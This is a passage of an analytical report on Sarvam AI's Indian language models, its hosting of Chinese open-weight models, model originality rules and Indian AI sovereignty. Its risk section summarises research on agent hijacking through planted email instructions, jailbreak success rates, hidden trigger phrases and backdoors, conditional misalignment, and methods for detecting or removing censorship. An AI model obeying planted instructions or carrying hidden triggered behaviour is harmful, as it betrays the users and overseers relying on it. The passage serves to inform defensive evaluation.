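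In Naver's case, critics found that the part of its model that processes images closely matched the one in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The match also held up under a measure that subtracts the average first, and Naver acknowledged using Alibaba's component. It argued that this was a sensible engineering choice and that the core of the model, which handles language and reasoning, was its own.

The ministry announced its decision on 15 January. Naver's overall score was high enough to advance, but the ministry eliminated it for failing the originality condition. NC AI was eliminated because its score was too low. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage continued, and in February the ministry filled a vacant place with another startup, Motif Technologies.

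The ministry dropped Naver over one component, under a rule that people could apply. The rule allowed copied designs but not copied weights, and a company could prove its case with records it already had. The decision may still seem harsh, since reading images is a small part of what such a model does, and Naver had itself trained the language part, which takes most of the skill and expense.

Sarvam-M would fail the Korean rule. Sarvam 105B would pass if the company's account is right, and its DeepSeek-style attention wouldn't count against it. It takes only text, so it doesn't raise Naver's problem. But the rule has a weakness that matters for Sarvam, because a developer can reset the weights and still train the new ones largely on a foreign model's answers.

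### Sarvam 105B beside the Chinese models

There seem to be no published scores on the same tests for both 105B and the Chinese models Sarvam now sells. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* shows no result for 105B on the new version of its index, and Sarvam's catalogue lists prices but no scores. The best available comparison is with earlier models from DeepSeek and Z.ai.

Sarvam AI published the scores below with the weights in March 2026. The DeepSeek model is the May 2025 version of R1, which has more than six times as many parameters as Sarvam's model.

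| Test | What it asks for | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 25 | Competition mathematics | 88.3 | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 78.7 | 75.0 | 81.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Short programming problems | 71.7 | 59.5 | 73.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 45.0 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| Tau2 | Customer service using tools | 68.3 | 53.2 | 62.0 |
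| BrowseComp | Difficult web searches | 49.5 | 21.3 | 3.2 |

On these figures, Sarvam 105B beats GLM-4.5-Air at everything except repairing software, and it wins 13 of the 14 tests in the company's full list. The web search result against R1 is less impressive than it looks, because DeepSeek designed R1 mainly for reasoning and not for long searches with tools.

Artificial Analysis found nearly the opposite order in April. On its general index, which combines several tests, Sarvam 105B scored 18 and GLM-4.5-Air scored 23. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, also similar in size, scored 33. Sarvam 30B scored 12, while the Chinese GLM-4.7-Flash, which also has about 30 billion parameters, scored 30. Sarvam-M had scored 8, so the company had improved a lot in a year but was still well behind.

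Artificial Analysis adds in 105B's defense that rival models of its size all use more parameters per token. GLM-4.5-Air does, at 12 billion. But OpenAI says gpt-oss-120b, which had the highest score of the group, uses 5.1 billion, about half as many as Sarvam's model.

The details explain some of the disagreement. Sarvam 105B beat GLM-4.5-Air on the agentic part of the index, by 25 to 21, and on a test of professional tasks. This agrees with Sarvam's own results for customer service. On harder programming work in a computer terminal, it completed only 1.5 per cent of the tasks, against 20.5 per cent for GLM-4.5-Air. For the bank in Pune, its result on a test of factual knowledge that subtracts points for wrong answers should matter more than any mathematics score. It scored −60, because it tended to answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know.

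Results from an outside tester with no stake in Sarvam deserve more weight than the company's own table, because developers choose tests that suit their models. Sarvam also mistakenly gives two AIME 25 scores for the 30B model, 80.0 in a table and 88.3 in the text.

Sarvam should have an advantage in Indian languages, but the only substantial test results for them are its own. The company wrote 110 prompts in English, 50 for general chat and the rest for science, mathematics and programming. It translated them into 22 Indian languages, each in its native script and in Roman letters, for a total of 4,840 prompts. Google's Gemini 3 then compared pairs of answers for fluency, correct language and script, usefulness and length. Sarvam gave it reference answers by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to help it judge usefulness. Sarvam 105B won 90 per cent of the comparisons on average, and 84 per cent in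 the technical subjects.

The inclusion of Roman script is a strength, because many Indians type that way. But a win rate doesn't show how large the difference was, and an answer can win on fluency while getting the bank's rules wrong. Many Indian speakers would also be better than Gemini at judging whether Marathi sounds natural. The results are also old now. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) added Sarvam's two models on 6 March, before DeepSeek had released V4 or the V4.1 Flash that Sarvam sells today.

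Sarvam has since replaced the weights. The new version, Sarvam-105B-1711, was released on 22 November and averaged 73.9 across eight tests of conversational agents. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite averaged 74.0 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 66.3, according to a post on X that Kanchwala reports. These results also come from Sarvam's internal testing, and the reported comparison includes no Chinese model. Sarvam still advertises the March scores beside the new weights in its documentation, so customers can't tell from it how much has changed.

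### Does selling both mean that the Indian model falls short?

Sarvam clearly needs DeepSeek or Kimi for some work, because some customers want things that its own model can't do, such as reading images, taking in a million tokens at once or carrying out long programming jobs. Kumar's stated reasons for Token Factory are that Indian companies want their data kept in the country and want quick responses. Those reasons explain why a customer might choose Sarvam over a foreign host, but they don't explain why Sarvam needs the Chinese models, since Sarvam 105B already offers local data storage and quick responses.

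The prices suggest the same, since output from Kimi K3.1 Pro costs 38 times as much as output from Sarvam 105B. Anyone who pays that much must believe the Indian model would not do the job.

The low-priced models are closer substitutes, and customers' different needs are a better explanation. An insurance company that wants a voice agent to speak colloquial Tamil has little need for a model that is good at using a computer terminal. Sarvam also designed its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, to use fewer tokens per word in Indian scripts. Customers pay by the token, so this can matter as much as the list price. If a reply in Marathi took 400 tokens on Sarvam 105B and 600 on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it would cost one paisa on Sarvam and 3.3 paise on DeepSeek at current rates, although DeepSeek's price per token is only 2.2 times as high.

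The figures of 400 and 600 are hypothetical, but the bank could find the real ones by sending the same hundred questions to both models. It should also have Marathi speakers mark the answers. A good result for Sarvam 105B would support the view that India has built something useful that the Chinese laboratories had not made the effort to build. If the result is bad, the main reason to buy the model would be its low price, which is only introductory.

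None of this affects whether the model is indigenous, since a wholly Indian model can still be mediocre. Jaspreet Bindra, who runs the consultancy AI & Beyond, told Business Today that the achievement was having the capability in-house at whatever scale, and that comparing size with the world's leaders missed the point. That is fair for a first attempt, but it becomes less persuasive if Indian companies keep choosing foreign models for their most demanding work.

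### The trillion-parameter model

Sarvam evidently doesn't intend to stay in the cheap, Indian-language part of the market. At its developer conference at the end of July 2026, Kumar said the company was training a model of more than a trillion parameters from scratch in India. It was meant to compete in coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific research. Kanchwala reported that Sarvam expected it within six months, which would be by the end of January 2027. The company named Devendra Singh Chaplot, formerly of Mistral, as an adviser on the work.

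A Chinese report of 31 August, 凤凰网's *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026), repeated the six-month deadline. Counting from that date would put the deadline a month later, but the report was probably just repeating the July target. It quoted Hemant Mohapatra of Lightspeed, one of Sarvam's investors, as expecting a globally competitive model, and noted that the leading American and Chinese models would still be larger.

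Sarvam does not seem to have released the model by early December, but it isn't late yet. Krishnan said in November that the government was continuing to support it, which suggests that work is under way. Sarvam has not announced the design, the amount of training text or how many parameters will be active for each token, and the last two determine most of the cost.

Sarvam looks able to do the computing by the deadline. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token, on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, that takes about four times as much computation as Sarvam 105B, or some 2.4 million GPU-hours at DeepSeek's efficiency. Two thousand of the older chips DeepSeek used would need 50 days. Sarvam's 2,000 Blackwells are faster, though it may also need them to serve customers. It is harder to predict how long making the model good will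 take. Sarvam has never trained anything near this size, and its last model was weakest in programming, which is one of the new model's main purposes.

Sarvam will also be under more pressure to borrow than before. A late or disappointing model would embarrass both Sarvam and MeitY, while strong Chinese weights of about the right size are free to download. If the new model reads images, Sarvam could save months by taking the image-reading part from Qwen, as Naver did. MeitY could prevent a repeat of the Korean argument by saying now whether such a model would count as indigenous, and by asking for the training logs and early copies of the weights along with the finished model.

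## What risks remain when a Chinese model runs on Indian servers

Krishnan and Sarvam's founders answered the charge that Chinese models are a security risk by discussing where the data goes. Local hosting largely solves the data problem, but it does much less to address slanted answers, weak safeguards, faulty code or hidden behaviour. It also requires the customer to trust a new company.

### What local hosting removes

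A file of weights can't open a network connection, so DeepSeek could receive the bank's questions only if Sarvam's software sent them or the bank gave the model tools that reach the internet. Developers sometimes publish small programs alongside their weights. These programs can open a connection, so a careful host reads their code before running them.

Tools are the bigger exception. Many businesses now use models as agents, which can read email, search the web or run commands. An agent that can read customers' letters and also send messages can leak data, whichever country it runs in. American officials fear that Chinese models contain backdoors designed to do this. Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor writes in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (2026) that nobody has established the existence of such backdoors with solid evidence.

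Local hosting also removes any filters that the developer runs on its own servers. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested a range of models on questions about company reports. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 of the questions through Moonshot's own service but answered the same 20 through another company's. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested answers about Taiwan's sovereignty. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned error codes for some sensitive prompts, probably because a filter caught them before they reached the model.

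### Political slant

However, some of the censorship is in the model's weights, so it remains when the model runs on Indian servers. Chinese rules require public AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and developers seem to train their models accordingly.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, published in September 2026, tested ten American, Chinese and other open-weight models on the same requests, changing only the setting. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the activity concerned China than when it concerned another country, real or invented. They were especially likely to refuse requests that would mobilise people, even peacefully and in support of the government. The gap also appeared among open-weight models, though the experiments couldn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the filters around them.

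CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, ran the test most relevant to Sarvam's best-known Chinese offering, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Token Factory. As Albergotti reported in July, CTGT gave the model's predecessor, V4 Flash, 152 questions about China, each paired with a similar question that didn't mention China. V4 Flash refused politically sensitive questions or answered them in China's favour. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, it replied that there was no evidence they existed.

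The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has tried to measure the slant. In December 2025 it reported that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when the model was questioned in Chinese, seven per cent in English, and minimal shares in Spanish and Arabic. Three months earlier, CAISI had found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as American models did. CAISI isn't neutral. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the DeepSeek results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". But university and company researchers have found the same kind of slant, so CAISI's findings are hard to dismiss as American politics.

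*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models 100 questions on topics sensitive in China and measured how far each model strayed from a mostly Western comparison group. DeepSeek-R1 strayed consistently in all ten categories, but a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud business did not. Neither copy stood out on 100 questions about American politics. Amazon may have added instructions or filters, or changed the model in some other way. Local hosting therefore gives the host a chance to reduce the slant, but there is no reason to expect that moving the server alone will remove it.

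How much this matters depends on the customer. In the study of financial questions, eight Chinese models refused to answer 18 times in 23,736 attempts, or about once in 1,300. Fifteen of those refusals came from three DeepSeek models, which declined the same five questions about the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. No model from outside China refused any question. A bank customer reporting a lost card would not notice these refusals.

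A publisher of school textbooks has more reason to worry, as does a ministry drafting a note on the border. A reader will see a refusal but may not notice when an answer leaves something out. Because Kimi's answers differed so much between Chinese and English, results in other languages are a poor guide to how a model will answer in Hindi or Marathi. Indian buyers with this kind of work should run tests in their own languages, with questions on subjects such as Arunachal Pradesh, the Indian state that China claims.

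### Resistance to harmful instructions

A user may try to persuade a model to give help it should refuse, which is called jailbreaking. In agent hijacking, an outsider hides instructions in an email or document for someone else's agent to read and obey. Hijacking is the greater concern for a bank, because anyone can write to its complaints address, and an assistant that reads the complaints may also have access to accounts.

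The most useful recent test is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026). CAISI had models work in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and planted malicious instructions in all three. It took 31 publicly known attacks and used whichever worked best against each model. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept inventing new attacks, and GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

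That is a big change from September 2025, when CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with eight per cent for the American models.

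The improvement at Z.ai suggests that weak resistance to hijacking isn't inherent in Chinese models, but other Chinese models may not have improved as much. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably more robust than the other Chinese models it tested, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, so swapping one model for another in Sarvam's catalogue could change the bank's risk.

GLM-5.2 did less well at withholding dangerous help. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about computer attacks, but none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build working attacks on known software flaws without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

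Similarly, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders, it got through 17 of 32 steps on average and completed the whole attack once in ten tries. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, but the testers had switched off those models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the public versions would have refused.

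This danger threatens other people more than Sarvam's customers. Keeping Kimi out of Token Factory would do little to reduce it, because an attacker can download the weights. CAISI notes that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards. An attacker might prefer a private copy, since a commercial host can watch for abuse and close accounts.

CAISI compared GLM-5.2 without added filters against American models with their filters on. That comparison is fair for a buyer of the bare weights, but Sarvam could add its own filters, and it is unclear whether it has. Filters could make a large difference. Anzen Research, a small group that audited Kimi K3 in August, found that the provider's filter, the reasoning settings and the framing of a scenario could each change its estimates several-fold. The bank would need a test of Token Factory itself to know how safe the service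 is.

### Faults in generated code

Software companies use these models to write programs, and a flaw in a program can cause harm long after it is written. CrowdStrike, an American security company, examined whether politics influenced such flaws in its paper *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025).

CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and varied a short, irrelevant description of the customer, such as a bank or an industrial control system based in Tibet. It paired each task with each of 121 descriptions and sent every pairing five times, for 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model then scored the code for security. A human checked 85 of the scores, and the scoring model was right about whether the code was vulnerable 91 per cent of the time.

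When the prompt contained no trigger words, 19 per cent of R1's programs had security flaws, compared with 27.2 per cent when the prompt asked for code for the industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, but it is 43 per cent, or about eight more flawed programs in every hundred.

The headline figure of 27.2 per cent comes from only 250 responses to one description, so it represents 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the ordinary rate. A gap of 20 would probably not be chance if this were the only description tested, but it is weaker evidence as the most striking result from 120 descriptions. CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when the description mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, and this pattern across related topics is better evidence.

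R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 per cent of the time, while Western models almost always agreed. In some cases its visible reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, followed by a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights without any outside filter, so the refusals must have come from training.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek taught R1 to write bad code. Its hypothesis is that political training gave the model negative associations with certain groups, and that these affected unrelated work. The effect would matter to customers whatever its cause. India is home to the Tibetan government in exile, and a contractor building that government's payroll system should not use R1 without thoroughly reviewing its code. For most Indian companies, the larger problem is R1's ordinary rate of vulnerable code, 19 per cent, and they also need to check what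 it writes.

### How closely the tests match what Sarvam sells

CrowdStrike tested a model from January 2025, and most of the other evidence also concerns earlier versions of the models in Token Factory.

| Test | Model tested | Copy used | Western models compared? | Nearest model in Token Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Tested before the planned release of the weights | Yes, for capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
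| CTGT, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Not stated | Only as judges | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Downloaded weights | Yes | GLM-5.3 |
| CAISI, December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Not stated in the summary | Yes | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| CrowdStrike, November 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Downloaded weights | Yes | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Not stated in the summary | Yes | DeepSeek V4 Pro |

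Sarvam sells DeepSeek V4 Pro under that name. CAISI (2026) evaluated the model on CAISI's own machines in April, but only for capability and cost. The weaknesses found in 2025 are a reason to test the current models, but they don't prove that these models have the same faults.

### Can inspection rule out hidden behaviour?

The hardest risk to assess is a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. A developer could in principle train a model to act normally until a particular phrase appears in its input. The host has the complete weights, but an expert can't simply read them to find such a trigger, because whatever the model has learned is spread over billions of numbers that researchers can interpret only in part.

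Testing the model's answers helps find common faults. If a tester tries *N* typical prompts and sees no failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*N*. For 30,000 prompts, that limit is one in 10,000, which still allows up to ten failures a day if the model handles 100,000 exchanges daily.

Ordinary testing is very unlikely to find a secret phrase that triggers hidden behaviour in a model. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10¹⁵ three-word sequences, so a billion tests would cover only one millionth of them.

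A developer can also create such behaviour by accident. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers further trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mixture of insecure code and harmless examples. The model seemed well behaved in standard tests, but it gave harmful answers when its instructions mentioned coding, and did so more often as the share of insecure code grew. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern. The researchers' training caused the fault, so this isn't evidence against the model that DeepSeek released. But passing standard tests is weak reassurance about a model from any country.

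Examining a model's internal activity can catch some of what ordinary tests miss. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) needs two versions of a model, one from before the final stages of training and one from after. Researchers train the earlier version to reproduce the later one's internal activity on harmless text. They then give both versions prompts on many topics and look for topics where the activity still differs, because special training on a topic should leave a difference.

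In Alibaba's Qwen2.5, politically sensitive Chinese topics produced the largest gap of any group, while the same procedure on Meta's Llama 2 produced no such gap. This is good evidence that Alibaba's later training treated those topics differently, though it doesn't show why. But the researchers included Chinese politics because they already suspected that topic. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger may never include the right prompts.

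Inspection can find some hidden behaviour, but it can't certify that none exists. Open weights still have an advantage over closed American models, which an Indian buyer can't examine at all. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how outside groups altered R1 to answer political questions while largely preserving its other abilities. One group did this by removing the parameters most associated with censorship. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), researchers studied Qwen models that refuse to state sensitive facts or misstate them, and found that further training for honesty was among the best ways to get the models to reveal those facts. A host that can remove censorship can also remove useful safeguards, so customers should ask what it has changed.

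Training a new model on a Chinese model's answers is a less certain way to avoid its censorship and bias. CTGT did this with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and its new model did not inherit the censorship. But CrowdStrike found that a smaller model trained on R1's answers was often more biased than R1. CTGT designed its model for financial reasoning, so the training text may have contained less political material. CTGT also tested only one pair of models.

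A bank can limit the damage a hidden behaviour could do by restricting what the model can do on its own. A model that only drafts replies for a clerk to approve can't move money or send files, whatever is in its weights. If the bank uses the model as an agent, it could block access to the open internet and require a person to approve payments. The bank doesn't need to guess DeepSeek's intentions to take these precautions, which would also be sensible with GPT-6 or Sarvam 105B.

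### The host as a risk

Local hosting also makes Sarvam a target, because an attacker who broke into its systems might reach text from many Indian companies at once. The risk would be the same if Token Factory sold only Indian models.

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan write that the datasets of prompts and replies sold in underground markets can also contain browser cookies and the keys to software repositories. They cite a report in which the industrial security company Dragos raises concerns that some inference providers lose data or ignore customers' instructions not to keep it. They don't name the providers or allege that Sarvam has lost data.

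The quoted price of around $1,000 a terabyte is very low. Sarvam says it serves 450 billion tokens a day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which would come to 1.8 terabytes at about four bytes per token. A full day's prompts and replies would therefore sell for about $1,800, but a single working password among them could cost a bank far more.

Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue that a provider's security becomes part of its customer's, and that India has no mature standard for judging it. A customer such as a bank has no easy way to check whether deleted text is gone, who at Sarvam can read it before then, or whether one customer's cached text is kept separate from another's, though Sarvam's contracts may address these questions. A useful standard would have independent auditors check these things. It could also require the host to disclose which version of a model it runs and what filters it has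 added, since the Amazon and Kimi results suggest that the same model can behave differently on two services.

The government could do more about this risk than about any of the others that remain. It could set rules for companies that run DeepSeek's models in India, but it can't change how DeepSeek trains them.

### How India has treated Chinese AI

India has restricted Chinese apps much more than Chinese model weights. Since 2020 it has banned more than 300 apps and services linked to China, including TikTok and WeChat, on national security grounds. Kowatek's *India lauds Chinese AI lab DeepSeek*, a repost of a TechCrunch story, therefore calls the 2025 plan to host DeepSeek a rare opening for Chinese technology.

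On 29 January 2025, the finance ministry's Department of Expenditure advised staff to strictly avoid AI tools on office computers because they put government data and documents at risk. Rediff's *Finance ministry bans ChatGPT, DeepSeek on office devices over data risk* (2025) reports that the note named both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The advice may seem to contradict the IT minister, Vaishnaw, who the next day announced the plan to host DeepSeek and said that India had already done the same with Meta's Llama.

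The statements by the finance ministry and Vaishnaw both concern where the data goes. The ministry was worried about outside services, including American ones, and Vaishnaw said that local hosting would address privacy concerns, according to Telangana Today's *Indian servers to soon host Chinese AI platform DeepSeek* (2025). He added that the government would test any system that needed security testing. *Hosting DeepSeek in India will address data privacy concerns, minister says* (Patel, 2025) also reports that hosting was to follow security checks. Neither report explains what the checks would cover, or whether they would look at the model's behaviour.

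By November 2025 officials were worried about what a foreign provider could infer from prompts. Someone who can read a senior official's questions may be able to work out the government's priorities and policy timing, even if the official never uploads a secret document. Bordoloi's *GoI afraid of using foreign GenAI in absence of Indian ones?* (2025), which draws on a story in The Indian Express, describes this as a concern about foreign AI in general. Local hosting addresses it well if the host is trustworthy.

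In July 2026 the government's fact-checking unit dismissed as fake a report that MeitY had told ministries not to deploy cybersecurity models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to webindia123's *PIB Fact Check debunks report of MeitY advisory against OpenAI, Anthropic use* (2026). Krishnan said the government uses open-weight models internally in "harness-based services", Webindia123 reported. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions. His reason for using these models was to keep data in India, but that doesn't address the risks that come with the weights. A harness can increase those risks by letting the model act.

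No Indian rule seems to prohibit a company from hosting a Chinese open-weight model. Krishnan probably would not have defended Token Factory so openly if one did, and Vaishnaw had promised similar hosting. General laws, such as those on data protection, still apply to the host and its customers.

In early November, officials were considering asking critical sectors to avoid foreign frontier models, a request that could cover state as well as central government departments, Business Standard reported. As worded, the request would depend on who developed the model, so DeepSeek's weights could be off limits even on an isolated government server. Later that month, Krishnan instead judged open-weight models by where the data goes.

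It is unclear when the government will choose between them. Krishnan said in July that India might need a dedicated AI law as the risks changed, according to Rakesh Kumar's *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (2026). On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, but it had not appeared by 6 December, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation for the delay.

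## What sovereignty in AI requires

Krishnan argued for open-weight models on the grounds that they keep data in the country. Many of Sarvam's critics meant something else by sovereignty, as did Sarvam's founders earlier in the year. The word covers at least four kinds of control, and a country can have one without the others.

### Four kinds of control

A country controls its data if it can decide where models process its people's text and who may read it. It controls the use of a model if nobody abroad can switch off a system its businesses rely on. Its ability to build the next model depends on people, training data and experience. It controls its chips if it can buy and replace GPUs without another government's permission.

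The table compares three choices open to the bank in Pune. A closed foreign service is one like Anthropic's Claude.

| Control over | Closed foreign service | DeepSeek's model, hosted by Sarvam | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where data is processed | The provider decides, within its contract | Sarvam, in India | Sarvam or the customer, in India |
| Continued use | The provider or its government can end it | Anyone with a copy can go on running it | Anyone with a copy can go on running it |
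| Building the next model | India gains almost nothing | India gains skill in running models | India gains skill in training them |
| Chips | The provider's, outside Indian control | Imported | Imported |

The hosted DeepSeek model and Sarvam 105B would both let the bank process data locally, and nobody abroad could switch either of them off. Both also need Nvidia's chips. The only important difference is the ability to build the next model, so apart from any advantage in Indian languages, the sovereignty case for subsidising Sarvam 105B depends on what Sarvam learned by making it.

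Even that skill relies partly on foreign products. NVIDIA lists its GPUs, networking equipment, NeMo software and Nemotron datasets among the products Sarvam used. Sarvam says it curated its training data in-house, which it could have done with data that others made. But its use of NVIDIA's datasets is harder to reconcile with Kumar's claim of "no data dependency".

In March, Raghavan described sovereignty to Business Today as a set of layers, starting with energy, then chips, the skill of running imported systems efficiently at scale, models, platforms and finally applications. On chips, he said, "We are not in that race today. We will have to import." He thought this might change in about five years. He also said India had a gap in its ability to run imported systems. Eight months later, Sarvam opened a business that runs them.

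Raghavan's layers describe what a country can make for itself, not what others can deny it. Even if India made no chips, it could still be fairly safe if several countries competed to sell them. It could also train excellent models and be stuck because it couldn't get one imported part.

CIOL, an Indian technology site, reported that some observers questioned whether a model can be sovereign once its weights are public, because developers anywhere can use and change it. Publishing the weights of Sarvam 105B did not limit India's own use of the model. India lost only the power to keep it from others, which would matter for a military system but hardly matters for an assistant that answers questions in Marathi.

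### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most advanced models, for all foreign nationals. The order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Outlook Business. Anthropic disabled both models but kept its others running, as TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026) reported. The two models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

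The order seems to have had nothing to do with India. The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* traces it to Amazon's chief executive, who reportedly told the US treasury secretary that researchers had used Fable 5 to get information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic called the order disproportionate but complied at once. An Indian company that had built its software around Fable 5 lost access to the model for 19 days because of a dispute it wasn't involved in.

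Indian advocates of self-reliance took this as proof. Sridhar Vembu, a founder of the software company Zoho, declared globalisation dead. The policy expert Prasanto Roy said that American models "are bound to American geopolitics". In *'Don't confuse access with ownership'* (Business Today, 2026), published two days after the order, Kumar called the ban a good prompt for more people to see the need for sovereignty.

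The government asked the US for assurances of reliable access to AI technology. Krishnan was in Washington on 25 June, while both models were still off, for a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains. ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) quotes him as saying that if India was to use such technology, "we can't have abrupt cutoffs". He said the Americans had explained how they would ensure access was not an issue for "trusted partners".

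This assurance is weak. In his reported remarks, Krishnan did not explain who counts as a trusted partner, who decides, or what happens if the US government changes its position, and he mentioned no written agreement. The order had also applied to all foreigners, including those from friendly countries. Still, asking was sensible because India had no model of its own that could replace Fable 5, and the two governments agreed that no country could build all of AI alone.

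Local data processing would not have helped. Even if Anthropic had been serving Fable 5 to the bank from a data centre in Mumbai, and the bank's text had never left India, Anthropic would still have had to cut the bank off, because the order was based on the users' nationality. Krishnan's data argument in November therefore doesn't address the danger he raised in Washington in June. Open-weight models do address it, though not mainly because of where the data goes.

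### What a downloaded copy protects

If China had issued a similar order about DeepSeek, Sarvam could have kept serving V4.1 Flash from its own disks. DeepSeek cannot disable those copies remotely, and it would have trouble withdrawing its permission to use them. The Apache 2.0 licence makes the copyright grant perpetual and irrevocable. The MIT licence lacks those words, but a developer would have a weak case against people who had already taken copies under it, and would have to sue in India.

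This insurance is cheap. Even a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, so the bank could keep a copy on one hard drive. Running it takes a rack of GPUs, but the bank could rent those from another host if Sarvam closed. MeitY could store every important open-weight release, with the software needed to run it, for far less than one training subsidy.

By Kumar's distinction, a downloaded model gives its holder more than access, because nobody can take it back. It still isn't ownership in his sense, because the holder can't produce its successor. Getting one depends on DeepSeek continuing to publish its models, and either the company or the Chinese government could stop that. Alibaba has already kept the weights of its large Qwen3-Max private while publishing those of smaller models.

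A stored model loses its value quickly without new releases. DeepSeek's R1 was a sensation in January 2025, but 22 months later Sarvam left it out of its catalogue. A bank could use R1 for simple work for many years, but a software company would need a newer model to compete with rivals that had one.

An export ban would likewise leave the GPUs already in Indian data centres working but make it hard for India to get more. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited most countries, including India, to roughly 50,000 advanced GPUs each over three years, with some exceptions. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. The IndiaAI Mission's portal alone had around 40,000 GPUs by February 2026.

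Under a ban on chips, Sarvam could serve customers for years on the machines it has, though it could not easily add capacity. Training a much larger model would be harder. India's ability to build its own models therefore depends partly on the United States, and training an Indian model on American chips doesn't remove that dependence.

### The "digital colony" and Token Factory

In his 17 November keynote, reported by Business Standard, Raghavan said that Indians should not be proud of being the largest users of ChatGPT. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said, and compared this with the colonial trade in which India exported cotton and imported cloth. His company invited businesses to use models from China the same day, which made it easy to criticize.

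The comparison depends on a cycle in which Indian users send queries abroad, a foreign company trains its model on them, the model improves, and more Indians use it. Meanwhile, India pays for the finished product.

Token Factory breaks the cycle at the start, since the query stays in India and DeepSeek learns nothing from it. The cycle may even benefit Sarvam, whose general privacy policy lets it train on users' prompts and replies by default. Sarvam's next model could therefore be trained partly on DeepSeek's replies, which would complicate Sarvam's claim that the model is of local origin.

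But Raghavan also said that India was renting AI when it should be building sovereign models of its own. A business that rents Kimi K3.1 Pro from Sarvam is still using imported AI, even though Sarvam is Indian. The charge of inconsistency therefore has some force against his remarks about building, though not against his remarks about data. He never told Indians to avoid every foreign model, and Sarvam does build its own. But anyone who took the speech as a call to use Indian models had reason to be surprised that Sarvam offers Chinese ones.

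### Sarvam's reply

The founders' defence, spread over the Bloomberg interview in Business Standard and Kumar's later post on X, has five parts:

- Sarvam's motto is the same, and it will be a "full stack" AI company, one that works at every level from infrastructure to applications.
- Selling tokens helps to pay for building models.
- Investors, not the government, paid for the chips behind the service.
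- Token Factory keeps users' data in India.
- India imports most of its tokens, and Indian companies want a cheap and fast service at home.

The "full stack" part fits both the layers Raghavan listed in March and the plans Kanchwala reported in July, so it is more than an excuse made after the backlash.

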